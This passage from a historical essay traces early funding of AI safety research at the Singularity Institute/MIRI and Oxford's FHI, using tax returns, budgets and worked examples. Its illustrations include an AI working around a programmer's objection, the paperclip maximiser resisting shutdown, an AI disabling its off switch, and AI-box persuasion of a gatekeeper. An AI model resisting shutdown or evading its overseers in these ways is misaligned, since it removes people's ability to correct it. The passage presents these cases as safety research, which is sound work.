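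An invented example shows what difference this makes. Suppose an AI is considering two readings of its goal. Under reading A, Friendliness means helping people to live as they would choose. Under reading B, it means making people report that they are happy. The AI gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. It is thinking about putting a sedative in the water supply, which would be worth +10 if B is right and −50 if A is right. The expected value is

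0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

That is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0, so the AI would go ahead. Then a programmer objects. The AI thinks that an objection has a probability of 0.9 if A is right and 0.1 if B is right. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

The expected value of using the sedative falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, so the AI drops the idea. An AI with reading B as its fixed goal would still value the sedative at +10 after the objection. It might understand that the programmer was upset, but this would give it a reason to work around the programmer rather than stop.

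The scheme works only if the AI already has a fairly accurate idea of how people's words relate to what they want. If it thought an objection equally likely under both readings, the probability of A would stay at 0.1 and the AI would use the sedative. Somebody therefore has to build in that understanding or find a way for the AI to learn it safely.

A related part of the design, "causal validity semantics", deals with programmers' mistakes. The AI keeps a model of how it came to have its goals, from what the programmers intended, to what they typed, to what the program does. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus, the AI can use this model to recognise and correct the mistake, whereas an AI without the model would pursue the wrong goal.

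Yudkowsky also described ways a goal system could go wrong as the AI changed itself. In what he called a "subgoal stomp", a means replaces the end it was supposed to serve. For example, an AI that earns money to pay for medical research might end up pursuing only money. In "wireheading", an AI alters its own measure of success instead of doing what the measure was meant to track.

*Creating Friendly AI* was a theoretical design with no experiments, and Emerson later called it an informal precursor to the theory the institute needed. It was still research on preventing harm from superintelligent AI, so it meets the scope and activity criteria for the narrow sense. Outside the institute, Eric Drexler of the Foresight Institute and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel praised it in print. But they came from the same small circle of futurists, so their praise is only weak evidence that other people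 saw a research field.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In autobiographical posts from 2008, Yudkowsky described his "naturalistic awakening", when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. This implies that he had once thought it at least likely that one would. Someone who believes that has good reason to build a superintelligence quickly, because any delay postpones its help. The earlier belief would explain how he could care about human welfare and still want the Singularity by 2005.

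Timelines Wiki places Yudkowsky's awakening between 2000 and 2003. *Creating Friendly AI* suggests part of the change had happened by spring 2001, because he is unlikely to have written a long work on how to make an AI benevolent if he had been sure it would become so by itself. However, Burden et al. think he still seemed to believe then that people could control a superintelligence if they made it Friendly. Between 2001 and 2004, he seems to have become more pessimistic about how hard that would be.

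In 2002 Yudkowsky also ran the first "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI locked inside a computer and another person played the gatekeeper who could release it. One gatekeeper gave in on 8 March, a second in early July, and a third in August 2005. The experiments show that by early 2002 he was working on the idea that a superintelligence might be dangerous and hard to contain, though three conversations between people are little evidence of what an AI could do.

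Burden et al. report that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. That includes *Creating Friendly AI*, but the field's history could still start with it. Researchers often abandon their early theories, and a failed attempt to solve a problem is still work on that problem. The statement is more useful for dating his change of mind, which it suggests happened around 2002.

### "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

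In 2001 Yudkowsky asked how an AI could acquire a goal and keep it. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which he wrote around May 2004 and first called "Collective Volition", deals with what the goal should be. According to Burden et al., he proposed that the AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed.

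Suppose the people of a town want to divert a river to water their fields, not knowing that this will poison their wells. They would not want it if they knew, so the AI should leave the river alone even though everyone has asked for the change. Now suppose the town is also divided over building a dam, and would still be divided if everyone were well informed and had thought about it for years. Their wishes don't cohere, so the AI has no instruction to build a dam or to prevent one.

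Burden et al. point out that the proposal leaves many questions open, including how much agreement is enough, and that Yudkowsky meant it as a design philosophy, not a blueprint. An AI would also have to be extremely capable to work out what billions of people would want under conditions that have never existed. By the time anyone could test whether it was doing this correctly, it might already be too powerful to switch off.

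"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" shows that Yudkowsky was thinking hard about how a powerful AI could go wrong, but it describes what an AI should do once somebody has built it. In May 2004 the institute still planned to build that AI itself, so the paper does not mark the turn from building AI to making it safe.

### Changes in aims and in spending

Yudkowsky's change of mind did not immediately alter the institute's published aims. In April 2003, he was still looking for "extremely bright programmers". In May 2004, Emerson said the institute's main project was to develop software that would be the world's first artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities like those of a person. The project had two confirmed team members and was recruiting more.

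By then, however, the institute had a policy of not starting anything with a major potential for existential risk (a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) until there was proof that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. Emerson reported that the framework for building the AI was nearly complete but that much of the theory of Friendliness was not, so the project would have to wait. Yudkowsky had not mentioned such a condition in the April 2001 announcement. So at some point in those three years, safety went from being one part of the project to being something that could delay it.

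The institute's formal statement of purpose changed later than its policy. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute kept the wording from its first tax return until 2006. The 2007 version described its purpose as developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and supporting a community of researchers. Tax returns alone therefore don't show the change of policy before May 2004, and they give no reason to pick 2005.

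There is less evidence on spending. The institute paid Yudkowsky every year from 2002 to 2005, but he was not working only on safety. His main paper of 2002, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", was about how to build a mind. Emerson described the institute's seed AI design as derived from that paper, though much more comprehensive. In 2003 Yudkowsky published an introduction to Bayes' rule for a general audience. Counting the grants for 2002 and 2003 as safety spending is therefore risky, even if Yudkowsky already believed that safety was the most important problem. The cancellation of Flare in 2003 ended one project for building AI, but there is no sign that the money went to safety research instead.

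The appeal and the grant both suggest that the institute paid for safety research in 2004. It asked for money to support Yudkowsky's research on the theory of Friendly AI and gave him a research grant that year, and he wrote "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". The statement that no public funds went into his grants suggests that the grant did not come from the appeal. Even so, it would be odd if the institute had told donors that his work was safety research and then paid him from other sources to do something else.

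### Choosing between 2000 and 2005

A historian who cares most about organisations has a reasonable argument for 2000. The institute was founded that year, with donors and one person working full time on superintelligence. It gave its purpose for that tax year as creating a Friendly AI, which meant building the AI as well as making it Friendly. A historian who counts this should also count other AI projects whose founders intend to build something safe, including what they spend on building it. The payment criterion is also a problem, because no dated payment for research in 2000 has come to light.

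In 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, a substantial piece of research on the safety of superintelligent machines by Yudkowsky, whom it employed as a research fellow. He later rejected the work, but it was still research on AI safety, so the case for 2001 doesn't have to rely on intentions. That makes 2001 a better date than 2000 for when a funded organisation first produced research of this kind. It is less secure as a date for spending, since nothing yet shows how much the institute paid Yudkowsky that year, or whether it paid him at all. He may have been living on money that the Atkinses gave him directly.

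The first traceable payments date from 2002, when Yudkowsky was working at least partly on how to build an AI. By 2004 priorities had changed. That year is the first with a request for money specifically for safety research, a grant to the person who was to do it, and a rule that building an AI must wait. For someone who requires scope, purpose, activity and payment, 2004 is the earliest year with reasonably good evidence for all four. The appeal raised only $20,000, if it succeeded in full.

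The year 2005 is a sensible place to begin an account of the institute's growth, but it is too late for the start of its safety research. The usual reason for choosing 2005 is that the institute moved to Silicon Valley and turned its attention to identifying and managing the risks of AI. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February of that year. It also gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, its income rose, and Yudkowsky worked on chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. But the move doesn't show that the institute's purpose changed, and its policy of putting safety before building was already in place by May 2004. Wikipedia's description of the institute that November still included turning the theory into software.

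The return for 2001 could change this ranking. If it includes a grant or salary for Yudkowsky and describes his work as research on Friendly AI, then 2001 would meet all four criteria and there would no longer be a case for 2004. If it shows no payment to him, *Creating Friendly AI* would be important research for which the institute's accounts record no payment.

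## The Singularity Institute and MIRI after 2005

By 2005 the Singularity Institute had put safety ahead of building AI, so from then on it generally meets the purpose criterion. The activity criterion is harder to apply because the institute also spent money on a conference, a blog, rationality training and an open-source AI project, and the totals in its tax returns don't show how much went to research.

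### Thiel's gift

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the institute $100,000 in February 2006 as his half of the matching appeal that had opened in December. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015, later suggested that the institute "as we know it today was born" with this gift. The appeal may have raised as much as $200,000, more than twice the institute's income in 2004.

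The evidence for the payment is fairly thin. *SIAI*, the outside study of the institute's tax returns, bases its account of the payment on a discussion with the institute, not on a return. Thiel gave another $125,000 in 2007, and MIRI lists his foundation among the donors who have each given at least $500,000.

There is no sign that Thiel reserved the 2006 money for research. That year the institute began paying its officers salaries instead of grants, sharply increased their total pay, and held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI. February 2006 is a reasonable date for the start of the institute's growth, but the gift is weak evidence of when research began.

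### Income and spending, 2006 to 2013

The figures from 2010 onwards come from ProPublica, and most of those for earlier years from *SIAI*.

| Year | Income | Spending | Known items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | At least $100,000 | Not established | First Summit, free to attend |
| 2007 | At least $323,000 | Not established | Summit cost $101,577 |
| 2008 | Not established | More than income | First Summit with entry fees |
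| 2009 | Not established | Not established | $118,803 reported stolen |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $158,891 earned from programmes |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $282,134 earned from programmes |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $295,086 earned from programmes; $332,324 from selling assets |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,203 earned from programmes; $365,806 from selling assets |

The 2007 income figure is the sum of three large gifts, from Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra. The 2009 theft was embezzlement by a former contractor. According to Timelines Wiki, an intern discovered it that November, and the institute later recovered some of the money. Estimating the institute's spending from the fall in its bank balance would count the stolen money as spending on AI safety.

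### The Summit, the blog and the fellows

The institute ran the Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. In 2007 the event cost nearly a third as much as the three large donors gave. The institute began charging for entry and accepting sponsors in 2008, and by 2010 the Summit was making a small surplus. Until then, the Summit was the only source of the programme income reported in the institute's returns. If that income includes the sponsorships, the 2010 Summit cost a little under $158,891, or about a quarter of the institute's spending that year.

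Since the Summit covered its own costs, cancelling it would not have freed much money for research. Counting those costs still makes the institute's research budget look bigger than it was. The Summit also attracted supporters and donors, which was a good reason to hold it, but its costs were not research spending.

The charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, and its notes allow a rough estimate of the share of spending that went to research. GiveWell (2011) recorded yearly pay of about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for the president, Michael Vassar, $50,000 for the chief operating officer and $36,000 for Anna Salamon, a research fellow. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year.

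The two researchers' pay comes to $116,000, or $296,000 with the whole fellows programme included. If these rates held throughout 2011, research accounted for between 12% and 31% of the year's spending.

Even the lower figure may be too high, because Yudkowsky didn't spend all his time on research. From 2006 to 2009 he blogged almost daily about reasoning, science and ethics, in posts now known as the Sequences. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog on the same subjects, and in 2010 he began a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that teaches rational thinking. The idea, which may be right, was that people who reasoned better would be more likely to see the danger from AI and be able to work on it. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four major donors in 2013 first came across the institute through the Harry Potter story. But this work was recruitment and education rather than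 research, and the institute used the word "evangelism" for some of its own work when it spoke to GiveWell.

The estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out researchers on short contracts and any research by managers. The fellows did produce some research. In 2009 people at the institute presented papers on arms control for AI and on machine ethics, and Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote one on whether an idealised AI could calculate expected utilities.

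The institute still put some effort into building AI after 2005, when it is usually thought to have turned from that to making AI safe. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it backed his OpenCog project, an open-source attempt to build an AI with general abilities. Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for 11 interns, so the institute's share of the cost may have been small.

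Spending on rationality training is just as hard to separate out. The institute's staff set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to teach reasoning skills, formally announced it in spring 2012, and were treating it as a separate organisation by December. During a July 2012 fundraiser, donors to the institute could earmark gifts for CFAR, and the matching money for those gifts also went to CFAR. Some of the institute's 2012 income was therefore for rationality training, but the amount is unknown.

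### Unpublished technical work, 2005 to 2007

Between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky worked at different times with Peter de Blanc, Nick Hay and Marcello Herreshoff. They studied mathematical problems that they expected a Friendly AI project to face. One was reflective decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose when it can change its own way of choosing. Another was a limit on self-reference that follows from Löb's theorem.

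Löb's theorem applies to any set of axioms strong enough to describe its own proofs. If one can prove from the axioms that "if statement S is provable, then S is true", one can already prove S. So if the axioms are consistent, one can't use them to prove that everything provable from them is true.

An AI that takes only actions it can prove safe runs into a problem when it considers replacing itself with a faster version that uses the same axioms and rule. Before it approves the replacement, it has to prove that any action the new version proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, an AI that could prove this for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. One way out is to give the new version slightly weaker axioms, which the old version can prove sound, but this works for only a limited number of upgrades. If the first AI's axioms have strength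 3, its successors' axioms have strengths 2, 1 and 0, and the last successor can't approve any further upgrade.

The group published almost none of this, partly to avoid speeding up AI development before safety work caught up. Yudkowsky set out some of the decision theory in "Timeless Decision Theory" in 2010, after discussions on LessWrong and at a workshop.

Unpublished work can count towards the date when spending began, because secret research, which companies and armies often fund, costs as much as published research. However, the evidence for these years comes mainly from the later recollections of people at the institute, and nothing shows how much of anyone's pay went to this work. Some of the work also concerned designs resembling AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, so a strict historian might class part of it as research on intelligence rather than safety.

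The institute's unpublished work from 2005 to 2007 is a poor way to date the field, because outsiders couldn't check the results, build on them or decide that they were working on the same problem. The work is some evidence that the institute was paying for safety research in those years, but it doesn't help with the recognition criterion. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new research private by default, so counting its papers would understate how much research it paid for after that.

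### Karnofsky's review

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked about the institute, and he explained why he would not recommend it.

He had three main objections to its arguments. First, he thought that a superintelligent AI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, since a small mistake in the goal or the program could be fatal. Acting on the institute's arguments might therefore increase the risk. Second, he thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own conclusions, and a tool. Google Maps, for example, shows the driver a route, which the driver can ignore. A very capable AI might work the same way, which would make much of the research on Friendliness unnecessary.

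His third objection was that the institute's case depended on many specific claims all being true. If five independent claims each have a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 17%.

He also doubted the organisation because it had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and because its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than developing AI or the theory of Friendliness, such as LessWrong posts and rationality training. The last criticism is the most relevant to the activity criterion, and it fits the estimate from GiveWell's interview.

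Yudkowsky replied in June to the point about tools. He argued that a program that searches for plans still needs a standard for what makes a plan good, and that people may be unable to check a plan far more complicated than a driving route. Designing a safe tool would therefore involve many of the same problems. The reply is convincing on this point, but it doesn't show that the institute was the right group to work on those problems.

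Muehlhauser answered the criticisms of the institute in July, accepting many of them and saying that it had improved. Since 2011 it had written its first strategic plan, started a donor database, adopted better bookkeeping and begun to publish monthly progress reports. These management improvements would not by themselves increase the share of money going to research. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, a progress check from the same year, the institute's management acknowledged that supporters were "anxious to see a shift from movement-building work to FAI research" (Friendly AI research).

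Timelines Wiki credits Karnofsky's review with prompting the institute to reconsider its research priorities. The strategic plan of August 2011 had already put research first, so the review can't have started the change, though it may have added to the pressure.

### The sale of the Summit and the new name

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley company that ran courses on new technology, announced that it had acquired the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's name and web domain. On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It needed a new name because it had sold the old one, although historians sometimes treat the choice as a statement of purpose, and the word "research" was presumably deliberate.

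The returns for 2012 and 2013 show income of $698,130 from selling assets. They don't identify the assets, but the dates fit a sale of the Summit paid for in two instalments.

The institute called its new direction a "profound transition" in the appeal it launched on the day of the announcement. It had sold its conference and was leaving rationality training to CFAR. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) invited donors to help raise up to $230,000 for the research programme. This was over eleven times the $20,000 the institute had hoped to raise for Yudkowsky's research in 2004.

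### What the money bought

The institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection from 11 to 18 November 2012. One result was the paper "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", which Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated in 2013. It examines how far a reasoner can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, a problem close to the one Löb's theorem raises.

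In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent mathematical language of any reasonable strength can't define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, someone could write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. They proved that probabilities can be assigned to all the sentences of such a language, including sentences about those same probabilities, so that for any sentence φ and any fractions a and b:

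if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

In other words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does.

The paradox then becomes harmless. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than ½". If P(G) were below ½, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were above ½, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, which would make P(G) equal to 0. Both are contradictions, so P(G) is exactly ½. The reasoner knows its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect, so it is certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower range around ½, but it can't tell whether P(G) is slightly below ½.

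The proof shows only that such probabilities exist. No computer could calculate them, and the result doesn't remove the obstacle to an AI approving its own successor. Donors had paid for one step in the theory of an idealised reasoner. The work is plainly research, it was an attempt to solve a safety problem, and outsiders could read and criticise it, though Karnofsky might well have asked whether anybody would ever use it to make a real AI safe.

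### 2013 as a starting date

The case for 2013 is that research had become the institute's main activity by then and remained so for about ten years. Before that, staff divided their time between research, the Summit and rationality training, and some of the research was never published.

The shift toward research was more gradual than the new name suggests, however. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), the institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, counting some that had slipped to 2013. The earlier total was low, so the increase is less impressive than it sounds, but it began before the name change, and the November workshop also came before it. MIRI continued other work in 2013 as well. It published an introductory book on AI risk by Muehlhauser and recorded 19 interviews with experts, which fall somewhere between research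 and outreach.

Total spending is a particularly bad guide to the institute's safety work in this period. It fell by 47% between 2012 and 2013, probably in large part because it no longer included the Summit and CFAR. A graph of yearly budgets would make it look as if the institute had cut its safety work almost in half just as it turned to research.

The label "executive compensation" on MIRI's returns can also mislead, because the line can include a researcher's pay. MIRI reported $221,132 under that label for 2013, almost a third of its spending. In the 2014 return, the same line covers only Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, and about 61% of it is Yudkowsky's pay and benefits. Yudkowsky was the institute's best-known researcher, but his pay appears with the executives' because he was on the board.

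2013 is a good date for the start of steady technical research at MIRI, and 2012 is almost as good. Spending on safety research began before either date, since the institute had been paying for some of it for at least eight years.

### After January 2024

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had made policy and public communication its top priorities during 2023, though it would continue some technical research. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems much better.

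MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its Form 990 for 2024, lists two programmes, research and outreach. One cost $3,249,354 and the other $1,758,513, out of total spending of $6,508,701. Research therefore took either 50% or 27% of the total, depending on which programme was larger. Management and fundraising account for the remaining $1.5 million. Since research depends on both, a historian could reasonably divide that sum between the two programmes in proportion to their cost, which would raise research's share to 65% or 35%.

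The research had also changed. MIRI describes its 2024 programme as technical research in support of AI governance, and its publications that year included work on how to verify international agreements about AI development and on what tests of AI systems can and can't establish. This is AI safety research in the narrow sense because it is meant to prevent catastrophe, and anyone who counts the institute's 2009 paper on arms control should count it too. But it differs in kind from the mathematics of 2013, and a series that tracks technical research on making AI systems themselves safe should leave most of it out.

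MIRI's formal purpose does not reflect the change. Its 2024 return still uses the mission statement it adopted in 2013, which includes a clause about building a smarter-than-human intelligence "with humane, stable goals" if necessary. A dataset that selects organisations by their stated purpose would therefore treat MIRI's 2013 and 2024 budgets alike, even though about a third of the 2024 budget did not pay for research on the most generous estimate of research spending.

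## The Future of Humanity Institute, from 2005

MIRI's budgets are hard to interpret because they mix research with outreach. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford spent most of its money on research, but for the first few years little of that research was about AI.

Some histories begin with FHI because it looked like the start of an academic subject. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it in 2005 and staffed it with salaried academics. Burden et al. describe FHI as an institute that "focuses on existential threats from advanced AI, among other big-picture questions". This description fits FHI's later work much better than the work of its first staff.

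### James Martin's gift

The money came from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Lifeboat Foundation (2007), which gave Martin an award for FHI's work, puts the gift at $100 million. Most of the gift went to other parts of the James Martin 21st Century School, a group of research institutes now called the Oxford Martin School.

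*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of FHI's first researchers, puts the School's initial funding for FHI at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of Martin's £70 million gift. A dataset that recorded the whole gift as the first academic funding for AI safety would overstate the amount more than fiftyfold, and by even more if only some of FHI's work concerned AI.

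Oxford's pages give different end dates for this support. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of direct funding to 2012, while its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) dates the end of funding to 2015. The dates probably differ because the School also supported FHI indirectly, through a second programme that paid £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014.

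Sandberg says 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from the insurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. The amounts he gives for these three sources roughly match those shares and total about £4.2 million. But they don't include the European Union grant for ENHANCE, which he calls FHI's first major project, so the true total was probably higher.

Most of the surviving yearly figures are second-hand. In September 2011, Sotala (2011) compared FHI with the Singularity Institute in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* to decide where to donate, and a reader replied with numbers from FHI's own reports. The budget was £203,665 for the year from November 2005 and £263,113 for the next. The reader also thought FHI had spent only £135,815 in the second year, but he wasn't sure he had read the tables correctly. If he had, about half of that year's budget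 went unspent, and treating the budget as spending would nearly double the figure.

### Bostrom's writing before 2005

Bostrom had been writing about AI for years before Martin paid him to do so. In a 1997 paper he asked whether people could know anything about the motives of a superintelligence, and whether one such machine could control another. In 2003 he described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips. Burden et al. explain that a more modest goal doesn't solve the problem. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to use the whole planet to keep checking.

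The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists Bostrom's doctorate at the London School of Economics until 2000, a lectureship at Yale from 2000 to 2002, and a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford from 2003 to 2005. His Yale salary is no better evidence of spending on AI safety than Turing's at Manchester, since it paid for a whole job. The fellowship is stronger evidence because it funded research. If his application named superintelligence as a subject, academic funding for AI safety in the narrow sense would begin in 2003, before FHI existed, but nobody has established what the application proposed.

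### What the first staff worked on

Martin's money supported a very small group. Sandberg recalls three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years. The list of names can look longer because it includes research associates, such as the economist Robin Hanson, who drew no salary from FHI.

ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. Its Oxford team studied ways of improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. Rebecca Roache joined in 2006 to work on the ethics of enhancement and new technology. Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel came that December, Hillerbrand to study decisions under risk and uncertainty and Shackel to work on theoretical ethics. In the summer term of 2006, the weekly seminar on topics relevant to FHI and its sister programme was to cover the moral status of the embryo, cognitive enhancement, and neuroscience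 and moral psychology, according to the *BEP Newsletter* (2006) of the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences.

FHI had to do some of this work to get funding. Sandberg writes that researchers felt strongly constrained to produce papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, and he quotes an insider's comment that a lack of unrestricted money forced the institute to "chase academic funding pots". FHI's members may therefore have cared more about AI than their publications suggest, but funders were paying for other things, which supports a later starting date for spending.

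The table combines the Timeline's staff list with Sandberg's history. It gives known arrivals and departures, not a complete payroll.

| Year | Changes in research staff | Work connected with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Sandberg and Roache join Bostrom, then Hillerbrand and Shackel | None established |
| 2007 | None known | Workshop on whole brain emulation |
| 2008 | Hillerbrand leaves | AI is one of several topics at a conference on global catastrophic risks |
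| 2009 | None known | Bostrom begins a book on existential risk with a chapter on AI |
| 2010 | Eric Mandelbaum joins | Technical report on controlling an AI |
| 2011 | Mandelbaum leaves; Stuart Armstrong joins | First conference devoted to AI; first AI safety post |
| 2012 | Daniel Dewey joins | Second AI safety post; conference on the risks of general AI |
| 2013 | Carl Frey, Vincent Müller and Nick Beckstead join | Conference on the philosophy of AI; week-long workshop led by MIRI |

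FHI's publications up to 2010 show much the same pattern. Its achievement report for 2008 to 2010 highlighted 22 journal articles, which Sotala found had 59 citations between them, 39 of them to a single paper on cognitive enhancement. Of the three events FHI organised in the period, two were on cognitive enhancement and the third was on governing a turbulent world.

### Dividing a mixed budget

The figures for October 2008 to September 2009 show how much the method of apportionment matters. FHI received £230,987 in donations, which its annual report described as about half the budget. That implies a total budget of roughly £462,000, or $711,000 at the exchange rate Sotala used. He put the Singularity Institute's 2009 revenue at $628,000, without naming his source, so the two organisations were about the same size.

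Staff time is one way to find the AI share. If n researchers spend fractions f₁ to fₙ of their time on AI, and overheads are divided in the same proportions as research, then the amount spent on AI out of a budget B is

B × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n.

FHI had about three paid researchers that year, Bostrom, Sandberg and Roache, and had hired none of them specifically to work on AI. Nobody recorded how many hours they worked on it. If Bostrom spent half his time on AI and the others spent none, AI's share would be one-sixth, or £77,000. Each additional tenth of one person's time would add £15,400.

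FHI's work on AI safety could also be dated by its publications. The *link dump future of humanity institute technical reports* lists three reports from 2008: a 5-page survey about global catastrophic risks, a 19-page record of a policy workshop, and a 130-page "roadmap" for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. The survey asked about AI along with other dangers, but none of the three was mainly about AI safety. Someone who considers brain emulation a kind of AI could still count the roadmap.

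| Method | AI share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | 100% | £462,000 |
| Staff hired to work on AI | 0% | £0 |
| Staff time, if Bostrom spent half of his on AI | 17% | £77,000 |
| Technical reports, without the roadmap | 0% | £0 |
| Technical reports, with the roadmap | 33% | £154,000 |
| Pages of technical reports, with the roadmap | 84% | £390,000 |

The last two figures are much too high. The roadmap describes what it would take to emulate a brain, and studying how to build something intelligent is not in itself safety research. Three reports are also a tiny sample, so one long document can outweigh the others. Staff time is a better basis because most of the money went on salaries, though here it depends on a guess about one man's working week. A reasonable estimate for 2008–09 is between nothing and about £80,000.

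### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg writes that FHI's members had discussed the risk from AI for many years, but it "wasn’t yet a core part of our academic research" before then. As the enhancement work wound down around 2010, AI research took its place.

Armstrong's 2010 technical report, "Utility Indifference", is an early example of the new research. It concerns an AI whose operators want to be able to shut it down. If the AI values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 2, it has a reason to disable the off switch. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's values so that it doesn't care which happens, in this case by adding 8 to the value of being shut down, so that it would gain nothing by disabling the switch.

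Later work found a flaw in the simplest version of this. Burden et al. report a result by Nate Soares and colleagues that an AI indifferent to shutdown has an incentive to take large risks and force its operators to shut it down unless things go very well. Suppose the AI can choose between a safe plan worth 10 and a gamble with an even chance of 20 or 0. Without the switch, the gamble is also worth 10 on average. But if the AI can get itself shut down whenever the gamble fails, and shutdown is worth 10, the average rises to

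½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15.

The AI would choose the gamble. Despite the fault, the report is plainly safety research in the narrow sense. It is less clear who paid for it. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists Armstrong as joining FHI in September 2011, about a year after he wrote the report, so he may have held an earlier position there or written it without one.

The first posts at FHI created expressly for AI risk seem to have been those of Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012. Sandberg says both men were hired as technical AI safety researchers. But in November 2012 Armstrong's work on AI safety still depended on general money that FHI could have spent on something else. Maxwell (2012), in *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reported that FHI was covering Armstrong's and Sandberg's pay from its "non-assigned" funds until it could secure grants for them.

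The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, or FutureTech, comes close to being the missing grant. Bostrom directed it from its launch in September 2011, and it was the source of the £1.2 million that the Martin School paid between 2012 and 2014. Its mission was to study "long-range technological change" and the social effects of "future transformative technologies", with no mention of AI. Its best-known product was an estimate by Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Some broad definitions of AI safety would include that research because it concerns a possible harm from AI, but it has little to do with preventing catastrophe. FutureTech helped fund FHI while FHI was turning to AI safety, so a historian can fairly count part of its budget, but listing it separately from FHI would count the £1.2 million twice.

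FHI also had an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety. It began before 2016, but its exact start date and size have not been established. FHI's earliest AI safety award with a firm date and amount came from FLI's 2015 competition.

If FHI's researchers in 2012 were Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong and Dewey, half of them held AI safety posts. Adding half of Bostrom's time, as in the 2008–09 estimate, brings the AI safety share to 63%. Applying that share to £400,000, an even third of the FutureTech money, gives £250,000. The sum is only illustrative, because FutureTech was not FHI's whole income and Dewey may not have worked a full year, but the increase from one-sixth in 2008–09 to well over half is too large to be an effect of the assumptions. By 2016, technical AI safety and AI strategy were two of FHI's four core research areas, according to its *Annual Review 2016*.

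### Two similar institutes

Two other candidates for an early date are the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which began in 2012. Both studied AI as one danger among several, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so their founding dates have the same weakness as FHI's. Their budgets would have to be split according to staff time on each project before any of the money could be counted towards AI safety. Armstrong's report is older than both organisations, so neither could supply the first date anyway.

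The Cambridge centre adds a complication because it shared people with FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, was instrumental in setting it up and became its founding executive director. In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2014), he listed among FHI's achievements the help its members had given to new centres at Cambridge and MIT. Oxford therefore paid for some of the work that created the Cambridge centre. A historian who assigns that time to Cambridge has to subtract it from Oxford and, either way, class it as organisation rather than research.

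### Gaps in the records

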